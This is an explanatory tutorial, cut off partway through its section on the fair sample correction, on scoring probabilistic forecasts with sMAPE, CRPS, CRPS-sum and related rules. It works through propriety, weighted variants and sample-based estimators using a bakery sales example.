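# Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts with CRPS, sMAPE and CRPS-sum

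## What is being scored: numbers, distributions and joint distributions

A forecast can be a single number, a probability distribution for one quantity, or a joint distribution of several quantities. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) scores single numbers, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores the distribution of one quantity. For a joint distribution, CRPS-sum scores the distribution of the quantities' total. All three compare the forecast with the actual outcome, and lower scores are better.

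### One number, then a distribution

A central bakery supplies bread to a small chain's three stores, A, B and C. Every evening the manager decides how many loaves to bake in total and how many to send to each store the next morning. "Sales" here means the number of loaves customers would buy if the stores never ran out.

The simplest kind of forecast is a point forecast, which gives one number for each future quantity, such as tomorrow's sales of 100 loaves at store A, 50 at B and 30 at C. Each number could be the mean of what the forecaster thinks possible or the median, the value that sales are as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean, while one trained to minimise absolute error learns to predict the median. The two can differ considerably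 when the quantity is skewed, as sales often are.

A point forecast is a single number, so it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution instead. For store A, suppose the forecaster considers 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 loaves equally likely. Each value is a sample, one possible outcome from the forecast distribution. Real systems usually produce a hundred samples or more, but this example uses five to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

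The cumulative distribution function, written F(x), gives the probability that the outcome is x or less. For store A, F(100) = 0.6, because three of the five values are 100 or lower, and F(95) = 0.4. Conversely, the quantile at level 0.8 is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least 0.8, which is 110 loaves for store A. A manager who accepts running out on one day in five would send 110. The quantile at level 0.5 is the median, 100.

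Instead of samples, some models give a fixed list of quantiles, for instance at levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Others give the parameters of a named family, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. A list that stops at 0.9 gives no quantiles for the top tenth of the distribution, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider it unreliable to extrapolate from there to the 0.99 level. A named family covers the whole range, but the forecast will be wrong if sales do not follow that family.

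### Several stores at once

The bakery's decision depends on the total, and a separate distribution for each store does not determine the distribution of the total. That requires a joint forecast, a single distribution over all three stores that includes how their figures vary together. The easiest way to write one down is as a set of scenarios, each giving a figure for every store on the same imagined day. The table shows two joint forecasts for tomorrow.

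| Scenario | Co-moving forecast (A, B, C) | Total | Offsetting forecast (A, B, C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 45, 20 | 145 | 80, 60, 35 | 175 |
| 2 | 90, 40, 25 | 155 | 90, 50, 40 | 180 |
| 3 | 100, 50, 30 | 180 | 100, 55, 25 | 180 |
| 4 | 110, 60, 40 | 210 | 110, 45, 30 | 185 |
| 5 | 120, 55, 35 | 210 | 120, 40, 20 | 180 |

Each store has the same set of values in both forecasts. Store B, for example, has 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 in both, but in a different order. The forecasts differ in the correlation between the stores, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. To compute it, we multiply the two stores' deviations from their own means in each scenario, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. The correlation between A and B is 400 / √(1000 × 250) = 0.8 in the co-moving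 forecast and −0.9 in the offsetting one. Rain that keeps customers at home all over town would produce something like the co-moving pattern, and shoppers who go to B whenever A is crowded would produce something like the offsetting one.

The 0.8 quantiles of the bakery's three stores add up to 110 + 55 + 35 = 200 loaves, but under neither forecast is 200 the 0.8 quantile of total demand, the level that demand exceeds one day in five. Under the co-moving forecast, the total exceeds 200 in two of the five scenarios, and its 0.8 quantile is 210. Under the offsetting forecast, the total never exceeds 185, and its 0.8 quantile is 180. The correct way to get a quantile of the total is to add the stores' demand within each scenario and then take the quantile of those sums.

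Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that any two continuous distributions are compatible with at least two joint distributions that give different probabilities for events that depend on both quantities, such as their sum crossing a threshold. The proof concerns successive time steps of one series, but the argument also applies to stores. It uses the two extreme cases, one where the quantities always rise and fall together and one where one always rises as the other falls. Any pair of single distributions is compatible with either case. Their example from finance is the chance that a portfolio loses more than 5% over five days. Accurate distributions for each of the five days are not enough to calculate this, because losses may cluster or cancel.

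*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an operator of a network of solar plants. The operator decides a day ahead which plants to close for maintenance and how much electricity to promise for each hour, and pays a heavy fine for any shortfall. If the forecast misses the links between sites, the operator could end up running plants in one area only, where a single bank of cloud would cut the whole output and lead to a fine.

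Many current forecasting systems cannot generate scenarios. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on many series so that they can forecast new ones with little or no further training. Two-thirds produced only point forecasts or a separate distribution from a named family for each time step. Speed is part of the reason. The first version of Chronos, one of these models, generated sampled paths, while its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles, and their developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts. According to *PathFM* (2026), which presents a model that generates whole paths, developers commonly judge time-series foundation models by point accuracy and by scores for one time step at a time, which do not determine the joint behaviour.

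### Horizons and evaluation windows

Forecasts usually cover more than the next day, and the forecast horizon is how far ahead they go. If the chain forecasts every Sunday night for the coming seven days, its horizon is seven days. A joint forecast can then cover days as well as stores, so that one scenario is a whole week of sales for the whole chain. The same caution applies to a week as to a set of stores. A line drawn through seven daily medians is usually smoother than a real week of sales, because taking the median of each day separately removes much of the day-to-day variation.

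To test the forecasts, the chain sets aside four weeks of past data that the forecaster has not used. Each week is an evaluation window. At the start of each window, the forecaster uses only earlier data to forecast the next seven days. This is called rolling evaluation, and for three stores it yields 3 × 7 × 4 = 84 forecasts for single stores on single days, and 28 for daily totals. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, works this way and averages results across windows. Repetition matters more when the forecasts are distributions than when they are single numbers. If the forecaster gave sales above 110 a 20% chance and store A sold 115, that one day doesn't show whether 20% was right. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, call it difficult, if not impossible, to evaluate a single probability forecast usefully.

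### Calibration and sharpness

Probabilistic forecasts are calibrated if, over many days, their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. When the forecaster gives an 80% chance of selling no more than some number of loaves, sales should stay at or below that number on about 80% of such days. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, so it can be measured before the outcomes are known. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions possible subject to calibration.

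Calibration alone is too weak a test, as the same paper shows with a simulation. Each day, the simulation draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and states the second distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and states the long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. The usual check for calibration evaluates each day's F at the outcome; for a calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters passed this check over 10,000 simulated days, but the ideal forecaster's central 90% interval is about 3.3 wide and the climatological one's is about 4.7. In the bread chain, the climatological forecaster would state the same wide distribution for a quiet Tuesday and a busy Saturday. A third simulated forecaster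 stated the wrong distribution every day and still passed the check almost perfectly, because the errors cancelled out over time.

### Scoring rules and why they must be proper

A scoring rule turns a forecast distribution F and an outcome y into one number, S(F, y). The chain can compare two forecasters by their average scores over all its forecasts. If the rule has a property called propriety, the scores reflect both calibration and sharpness.

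Write G for the distribution the outcome really comes from. A scoring rule is proper if, for every G and every alternative forecast F,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}[S(G,Y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}[S(F,Y)].$$

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Some older work, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), flips the sign so that higher scores are better. Most recent work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

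An improper rule leaves room for hedging, which means stating something other than what one believes in order to score better. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, give a very short example. Take the event that store A sells at least 100 loaves, which the forecaster believes has probability 0.6. Let the score be the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The expected score is

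0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p = 0.6 − 0.2p.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.6 and is scored by the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.48. Stating 1 gives 0.40, the lowest and therefore best expected score, so the rule rewards the forecaster for overstating their confidence. Squaring the difference fixes this, because the expected score becomes 0.24 + (p − 0.6)², which is smallest at p = 0.6. The squared version is called the Brier score after Glenn Brier, who in 1950 was looking for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs.

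The same thing happens with whole distributions, where the faulty rule can look sensible. Suppose the score is the squared distance between the outcome and each forecast value, averaged over the forecast. Bröcker and Smith show that this equals the squared error of the forecast's mean plus the forecast's variance. If the five values for store A are what the forecaster believes, the variance is 200, so the honest forecast has an expected score of 200 + 200 = 400. Forecasting sales of exactly 100 lowers the expected score to 200. Scoring only the mean makes the rule proper but not strictly proper, because a forecast of "0 or 200 loaves, equally likely" has the same expected score as the honest one, 200.

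Improper rules cause problems even when forecasters have no motive to cheat. Bröcker and Smith stress that an improper rule is internally inconsistent, since it can rank a wrong forecast above the distribution that produced the outcomes. This matters whenever someone uses a score to choose between models or to tune one. Gneiting and Raftery tested the effect on tuning with 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure 48 hours ahead over the North American Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model with different starting conditions. The spread of the five runs understated the real uncertainty, as typical errors were 1.55 times as large. Gneiting and Raftery therefore turned each forecast into a normal distribution whose standard deviation was the spread times a factor r, and looked for the r with the best average score. CRPS was best at r =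 1.62, and three other proper rules were best at 1.84, 2.18 and 2.41. Two improper rules, one equal to the forecast's density at the outcome and the other to the probability it gave to values within one millibar of the outcome, were best at 0.05 and 0.02, which would make the weather seem almost perfectly predictable.

The four proper rules also disagreed with one another. Their differences were small compared with the failure of the improper ones, but they suggest that propriety alone is not enough. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Marcotte and colleagues argue that, because propriety concerns expected scores, a proper rule may still fail to distinguish a flawed forecast from a correct one when there are only a few evaluation windows.

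### Which score for which question

Suppose the stores sell 110, 55 and 35 loaves tomorrow, 200 in total. sMAPE measures how far the single-number forecast for store A was off, relative to its size, using only the forecast of 100 and the outcome of 110. CRPS, which is strictly proper, measures how good the whole distribution for store A was. The bakery wants to know how good the distribution of the total was, which CRPS-sum measures. Marcotte and colleagues trace CRPS-sum to a 2019 paper by Salinas and colleagues.

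Of the three scores, only CRPS-sum can distinguish the co-moving forecast from the offsetting one. The two forecasts have the same medians, so they get the same sMAPE. They also give the same distribution for each store, so their CRPS averaged over the stores is the same whatever the stores sell.

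## Scoring one forecast distribution with CRPS

A forecast for tomorrow's sales at store A gives equal probability to 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 loaves, and the store then sells 110. The continuous ranked probability score of this forecast is 6 loaves. Three formulas give this score, and although they look different, papers use them interchangeably, so a reader needs to recognise all three.

### Three formulas for one score

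The usual definition works threshold by threshold. For each number of loaves x, the perfect answer for F(x) would have been 1 if sales turned out to be x or less and 0 if they were more. CRPS squares the gap between F(x) and the perfect answer and adds up the squares over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery, whose paper appeared in its journal version in 2007, credit this definition to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. The squared gap at one threshold is the Brier score for the event that sales are at most x, so CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. For store A, the gaps lie between 80 and 120 loaves:

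| Thresholds (loaves) | F(x) | Perfect answer | Squared gap | Squared gap × 10 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 90 to 100 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 100 to 110 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 110 to 120 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 6.0 |

The distance formula uses two independent draws from the forecast, X and X′:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

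The five values for store A lie 30, 20, 10, 0 and 10 loaves from the outcome, an average of 14. Two independent draws from the forecast lie 16 loaves apart on average, including cases where both draws are the same value. The score is therefore 14 − 16/2 = 6. The subtracted term offsets the penalty for spreading probability over several values. Without it, a forecaster would get the best expected score by putting all the probability on the median.

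The two formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. Write H(x) for 1{y ≤ x}. A threshold x separates a draw X from the outcome with probability F(x)(1 − H(x)) + H(x)(1 − F(x)), and adding this up over all thresholds gives E|X − y|. By the same reasoning, x separates X from X′ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Each threshold therefore contributes

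F(1 − H) + H(1 − F) − F(1 − F) = F² − 2FH + H = (F − H)²

to the distance formula. The last step works because H is always 0 or 1, so H = H².

The quantile formula starts from a decision. Suppose the manager sends q loaves to store A and customers want y. The pinball loss at level α charges α for every loaf of unmet demand and 1 − α for every loaf left over:

$$L_\alpha(q,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

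At α = 0.8, a missed sale costs four times as much as an unsold loaf, and the quantity with the lowest expected loss is the 0.8 quantile. CRPS is twice the integral of this loss over all levels, with the forecast's own quantile as the quantity sent:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1 L_\alpha\big(F^{-1}(\alpha),y\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The CRPS is therefore twice the average loss of a population of managers who all follow the forecast but weigh shortages against waste differently. For store A, the quantile is 80 at levels up to 0.2, and these levels contribute 0.6. The remaining four fifths of the scale contribute 1.2, 1.0, 0 and 0.2 respectively. The total is 3, so the CRPS is 6.

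To see why this matches the threshold formula, take a threshold x below the outcome. It lies between the quantile and the outcome for exactly the levels α up to F(x), and adds α to the loss at each of them. Twice the integral of α from 0 to F(x) is F(x)², which is the squared gap. Above the outcome, the same argument gives (1 − F(x))². Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, credit the quantile formula to Laio and Tamea (2007) but print it without the factor 2, which would halve the score under the definition of pinball loss used here.

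### Why the true distribution scores best

Let G be the distribution that sales really follow. At threshold x, sales are x or less with probability G(x), so the expected squared gap is

G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

Integrating over all thresholds gives the expected score:

$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\big[\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)\big]=\int\big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2dx+\int G(x)\big(1-G(x)\big)\,dx.$$

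The second integral does not depend on the forecast. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when F and G are the same distribution. CRPS is therefore strictly proper, and the penalty for forecasting the wrong distribution is the integrated squared distance between the forecast and the truth.

Suppose the five values for store A really are equally likely. The honest forecast has an expected score of 8 loaves. A forecast of exactly 100 loaves, which beat the honest one under the faulty squared-distance rule, has an expected score of 12. The forecast of "0 or 200 loaves, equally likely", which tied with the honest one when only the mean counted, has an expected score of 50.

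The proof works only if G has a finite mean. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has tails so heavy that its mean does not exist. For such distributions the second integral is infinite, so every forecast has an infinite expected score and the true distribution scores no better than any other. Gneiting and Raftery therefore call CRPS proper for all distributions on the real line and strictly proper for those with a finite mean. Bread sales are limited by how much the town can eat, so the bakery's distribution meets this condition.

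### Normal forecasts, near and far outcomes

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score has a closed form. Write z = (y − μ)/σ for the number of standard deviations between the mean and the outcome, Φ for the standard normal distribution function and φ for its density. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}\big(N(\mu,\sigma^2),y\big)=\sigma\Big[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\Big].$$

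This follows from the distance formula. The first two terms in the brackets, multiplied by σ, equal E|X − y|. The difference X − X′ is normal with standard deviation σ√2, so half its mean absolute value is σ/√π. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and an outcome of 0, the score is 2φ(0) − 1/√π = 0.7979 − 0.5642 = 0.2337.

The true distribution has a CRPS above 0 even when the outcome equals its mean. The table compares the true distribution, a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with one forecast half as wide and another twice as wide.

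| Forecast | CRPS if outcome is 0 | CRPS if outcome is 2 | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (σ = 0.5) | 0.117 | 1.718 | 0.610 |
| Correct (σ = 1) | 0.234 | 1.453 | 0.564 |
| Wide (σ = 2) | 0.467 | 1.205 | 0.656 |

The narrow forecast scores best when the outcome is close to the forecast center, and the wide one scores best when it is far away. The correct forecast scores best in neither case but has the best average score, which is all that a proper scoring rule guarantees. Choosing the best forecaster from one day's scores would therefore usually give the wrong one.

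### Units, and forecasts that are a single number

CRPS has the same units as the outcome, which makes it easy to interpret. A normal forecast for store A with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 loaves scores 2.34 loaves when the store sells exactly 100, ten times the 0.2337 above. Because the score is in loaves, a busy store will usually have a larger CRPS than a quiet one and so count for more in an average over stores.

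When the forecast is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error. If the forecaster says 100 loaves and the store sells 110, both draws in the distance formula are always 100, so the subtracted term is zero and the score is |100 − 110| = 10. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this lets us compare point forecasts directly with probabilistic ones. On this day the five-value forecast scores better, 6 against 10. If the store had sold exactly 100, the point forecast would have scored 0 and the five-value forecast 4.

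Replacing the absolute differences in the distance formula with distances between vectors gives the energy score, a score for a joint forecast of several stores.

### What a mean CRPS mixes together

A forecaster's mean CRPS over many days is hard to interpret alone. It depends partly on the forecaster and partly on how erratic the sales are. Arnold and colleagues split it into three parts:

mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

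To compute uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration, they score three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes: the original forecasts, a recalibrated version of them, and the distribution of all the outcomes, used as the forecast for every day. Uncertainty is the mean score of that fixed distribution. Discrimination is the uncertainty minus the mean score of the recalibrated forecasts, so it measures how well the forecaster tells one kind of day from another. Miscalibration is the mean score of the original forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones.

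One of their examples, which goes back to Candille and Talagrand in 2005, is simple enough to check by hand. Half the time the forecast is an even spread between −1 and 0, and half the time it is an even spread between 0 and 1. The forecaster always gets the side right. Within each side, though, the outcomes crowd towards the far end: on the positive side, the true probability of an outcome of at most z is z², where the forecast says z. The mean CRPS is 1/6, and it splits as

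1/6 = 1/30 − 4/15 + 2/5.

The miscalibration of 1/30 is the integral of (z − z²)² from 0 to 1, the same integrated squared distance as in the proof of propriety. Knowing the side lowers the score by 4/15, eight times as much as the wrong shape raises it.

The split also explains the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, in which an ideal forecaster and a climatological one both passed the calibration check. Both have zero miscalibration and an uncertainty of 0.798. The climatological forecaster has no discrimination and scores 0.798, while the ideal forecaster has a discrimination of 0.234 and scores 0.564.

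Arnold and colleagues examined forecasts of the next day's rainfall at Frankfurt Airport, made up of 52 runs of a European weather model. The mean CRPS was 0.75 millimetres, which equals 0.34 of miscalibration minus 0.80 of discrimination plus 1.21 of uncertainty. The forecasts were good at telling wet days from dry ones, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Recalibrating them with hindsight could have lowered the mean CRPS to 0.41. Statistical corrections fitted to earlier years improved the score considerably. Methods that impose a fixed shape on the distribution discriminated better, while more flexible methods were better calibrated. The mean CRPS rose as the forecasts reached further ahead, from one day to five, because discrimination fell.

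The uncertainty part is the same for every forecaster on the same days, so it cancels when the chain compares two of them. The other two parts depend on how one recalibrates. Grouping the days that had identical forecasts and using the outcomes in each group usually fails, because nearly every day has its own forecast. Each group then has one day, the recalibrated forecast is that day's outcome, and the whole CRPS counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by requiring recalibration to preserve order: if one forecast puts sales higher than another at every quantile, its recalibrated version must not put them lower at any quantile. For Frankfurt, their method gives a miscalibration of 0.34, while three older methods give 0.18, 0.16 and 0.08. The total of 0.75 depends only on the forecasts and the rain, but the split also depends on the recalibration method.

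### Why the tails count for little

A common objection to CRPS is that errors about rare, extreme outcomes barely affect the score. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, by Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a data centre whose electrical load is normal 95% of the time and surges the other 5%. A forecaster who predicts the normal load precisely but misses the surges can score better than one who captures the surges but is a little noisy the rest of the time, even though only the second forecast is useful for planning emergency cooling.

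The proof of propriety shows where this comes from. Suppose that on one day in a hundred an unannounced coach party raises sales at store A to 300 loaves, and on all other days the five usual values are equally likely. Consider three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Expected CRPS (loaves) | Excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true distribution | 9.821 | 0 |
| Ignores the coach parties | 9.840 | 0.019 |
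| Knows about the coach parties, but puts each usual value 2 loaves too high | 10.213 | 0.392 |

A two-loaf error on ordinary days adds twenty times as much to the average CRPS as leaving out the coach parties. At each threshold between 120 and 300 loaves, the forecaster who ignores them gives a probability that is off by only 0.01. The squared error is 0.0001, which adds up to just 0.018 over the 180 loaves. Even on the day of a coach party the scores are close, at 192 for the forecaster who ignored it and 188 for the one who gave it a 1% chance.

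To make more pairs of forecasts comparable, Arnold and colleagues cut off the tails of some forecasts, allowing the mean CRPS to change by at most a thousandth. For the rainfall forecasts with continuous distributions, they could usually cut at the highest rainfall observed or very slightly above it, so what those forecasts implied about record-breaking rain had almost no effect on their scores.

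Redhead and colleagues also tested whether various scores identify the forecasting model that leads to the best decisions. CRPS identified it in 0 of 20 cases when the decision was how to divide a portfolio among currencies, and in 0 of 20 when it was how much computing capacity to provide. Their own score, tailored to each decision, identified it in 16 and 20 cases, respectively. These results are weaker evidence about tails than they appear, because both decisions depend on how several quantities move together, which CRPS ignores by design, and because the plain quantile loss, a close relative of CRPS, identified the best model in all 20 capacity cases.

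### Comparison with the log score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it treats the tails very differently. Here are the three normal forecasts again, scored with natural logarithms:

| Forecast | Log score if outcome is 0 | Log score if outcome is 2 | Average log score |
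|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (σ = 0.5) | 0.226 | 8.226 | 2.226 |
| Correct (σ = 1) | 0.919 | 2.919 | 1.419 |
| Wide (σ = 2) | 1.612 | 2.112 | 1.737 |

Both scores rank the correct forecast first, as they must. CRPS ranks the narrow forecast second, while the log score ranks the wide one second by a large margin. Far from the centre of a normal forecast, CRPS grows in proportion to the outcome's distance from the centre, while the log score grows with the square of that distance. The log score therefore penalises overconfidence much more heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this kind of difference between proper scores.

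Despite this severity, the log score ignores how far a forecast's probability lies from the outcome. Suppose store A sells 110 loaves, after one forecaster said "100 or 110, equally likely" and another said "10 or 110, equally likely". Using probabilities in place of densities, both get a log score of 0.693, but their CRPS values are 2.5 and 25. Researchers have long disagreed about whether distance should matter. Gneiting and Raftery recount that Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability placed around the true value should count, while atmospheric scientists preferred scores that give credit for near misses. Bernardo also showed that, under mild conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends on the density at the outcome alone.

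The log score also needs a density, which CRPS does not. Rainfall forecasts usually lack one because they put positive probability on exactly zero, and Redhead and colleagues left out density-based scores because current time-series models output only quantiles or sampled paths. In the coach-party example, the forecast that puts every usual value two loaves too high would get an infinite log score on the first ordinary day, because it gave no probability to the exact number sold. Arnold and colleagues report that meteorologists and renewable-energy forecasters favour CRPS, while the log score is more popular in econometrics and machine learning.

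### Weighting the thresholds that matter

Scoring forecasts only on extreme days breaks propriety, even if those are the days the bakery cares about most. If the chain scored forecasts only on days with a coach party, the best strategy would be to predict 300 loaves every day. *Weighted scoring rules*, in the documentation of the software library scoringrules, gives the general result that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome favours a forecast that exaggerates the probability of the heavily weighted outcomes. Lerch and colleagues named this the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

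The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight on the thresholds instead:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(x)\,\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

Matheson and Winkler suggested such weights in 1976, and Gneiting and Ranjan developed the idea in 2011. The most common choice is w(x) = 1 above some threshold t and 0 below it. This is the same as censoring both the forecast and the outcome at t, meaning that every value below t is replaced by t, and then computing the ordinary CRPS.

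With t = 150 loaves, the forecaster who ignores the coach parties has an expected score of 1.500. The forecaster who knows the truth has 1.485, and so does the one who is two loaves off on ordinary days, because those errors now lie below the threshold. This reverses the ranking of the two imperfect forecasters. But the gap is still only 1% of the score and comes from one day in a hundred, so the chain would need a long record to detect it.

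*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this method. The paper requires a score focused on a region to depend only on the forecast within that region, and the threshold-weighted CRPS can violate this. In a small example from a 2023 version of the paper, outcomes fall between 0 and 3, evenly spread within each unit interval, and only the middle interval is of interest.

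| | Probability of 0 to 1 | Probability of 1 to 2 | Probability of 2 to 3 | Excess twCRPS on 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Matching forecast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/25 |
| Inflated forecast | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/75 |

The threshold-weighted CRPS gives the inflated forecast a better score, even though the matching forecast is exactly right about the middle interval and the inflated one is wrong. This happens because F(x) counts all the probability below x, so the matching forecast's error of 0.2 from the interval below is still present at every threshold in the middle interval.

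De Punder and colleagues propose censoring the values outside the region of interest, which means collapsing them into a single value, and then applying the original score. This works for any region and any strictly proper score. In their tests on financial, inflation and climate data, censored scores typically ruled out more forecasting methods than other ways of focusing a score did.

The criticism does not apply when the weight selects a single tail, meaning everything above or everything below one threshold. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) recalls Holzmann and Klar's proof that the weighted CRPS then depends only on that tail and identifies the true distribution there. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for forecasts of how long something will take when observation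 stops at a fixed time. Redhead and colleagues cite de Punder and colleagues for the broader claim that threshold-weighted scores generally fail, but that claim is too strong for the tails that most users care about.

Even for a middle region, the right score depends on what the user wants to know. De Punder and colleagues concede that scores that use information from outside the region can have their own merits and be statistically competitive. If the bakery is deciding whether to send 105 loaves to store A, it needs the probability that sales will exceed 105. A forecast that gets this probability wrong can lead to a bad decision, even if it describes the shape of the distribution between 100 and 110 well.

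## Computing CRPS from samples or quantiles

The formulas for CRPS assume that the whole forecast distribution is known, but most forecasting models return only samples or a few quantiles, so evaluators have to estimate the score. The usual estimates can differ by 10% for the same forecast, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

### The sample formula

The plain sample formula takes the distance formula and replaces its expectations with averages over the m samples:

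$$\widehat{\mathrm{CRPS}}=\frac1m\sum_i|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

The second sum counts each pair of samples once. Two draws can pick each pair in either order, which cancels the ½ in the distance formula.

Suppose a model gives four samples for store A, 80, 90, 110 and 120 loaves, and the store sells 110. The samples are 30, 20, 0 and 10 loaves from the outcome, 15 on average. The six pairs of samples differ by 10, 30, 40, 20, 30 and 10 loaves, 140 in total. Dividing this total by m² = 16 gives 8.75, so the score is 15 − 8.75 = 6.25 loaves.

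With 1,000 samples, there are almost half a million pairs to compare. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give an equivalent formula that only requires sorting the samples, which takes on the order of m log m steps instead of m². With the samples in ascending order, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₘ₎,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CRPS}}=\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(x_{(i)}-y\big)\Big(\mathbf 1\{y<x_{(i)}\}-\frac{i-\tfrac12}{m}\Big).$$

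For store A, the four terms are 30 × 1/8 = 3.75, 20 × 3/8 = 7.5, 0, and 10 × 1/8 = 1.25. They add up to 12.5, and multiplying by 2/4 gives 6.25 again. Each term is the pinball loss of one sorted sample, taken as the forecast's quantile at level 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8. The result is twice the average of these losses.

### Why the plain formula scores too high

Suppose the samples are independent draws from the forecast distribution F. The first average in the plain formula is then right on average. The second sum runs over m(m − 1)/2 pairs, each with an expected distance of E|X − X′|, so the expected value of the subtracted part is

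$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2m^2}\,\mathbb E|X-X'|=\frac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|-\frac{1}{2m}\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

The plain formula subtracts too little, which makes the expected score too high by E|X − X′|/(2m). When the forecast is the true distribution, the exact expected CRPS is E|X − X′|/2, so the relative error is 1/m, whatever the distribution. For a correct standard normal forecast, the exact expected CRPS is 0.564. The plain formula gives an average of 0.621 with 10 samples (10% too high) and 0.570 with 100 samples (1% too high).

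The excess grows with the spread of the forecast, so the plain formula favours forecasts that are too narrow. In the table, outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and forecasters draw their samples from a normal distribution with the correct mean.

| Samples | Expected plain score of the correct forecast | Standard deviation with the best expected plain score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.38 |
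| 4 | 0.705 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.570 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.564 | 1 |

With ten samples, a forecaster who uses a standard deviation of 0.83 gets an expected score of 0.615, which is better than the score of a forecaster who uses the true distribution. Under the exact CRPS, the narrower forecast would score worse, at 0.569 compared with 0.564 for the true distribution.

Scoring a small number of samples also favors the wrong distribution for yes-or-no events. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014), considers an event with probability 0.25 and computes the Brier score from the share of samples in which it occurs. With two samples, a forecaster does best by drawing from a distribution in which the event never happens. The best probability to draw with is 0.17 for four samples and 0.21 for eight.

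The bias also affects models trained to minimise CRPS. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) rewards a language model according to the plain CRPS of its sampled answers, and notes that the bias is inversely proportional to the number of samples. According to the table above, a model trained this way with ten samples at a time would learn a spread about 17% too small in the normal case.

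### The fair correction

The fair CRPS removes the excess by dividing the sum over pairs by m(m − 1) instead of m²:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CRPS}}_{\text{fair}}=\frac1m\sum_i|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

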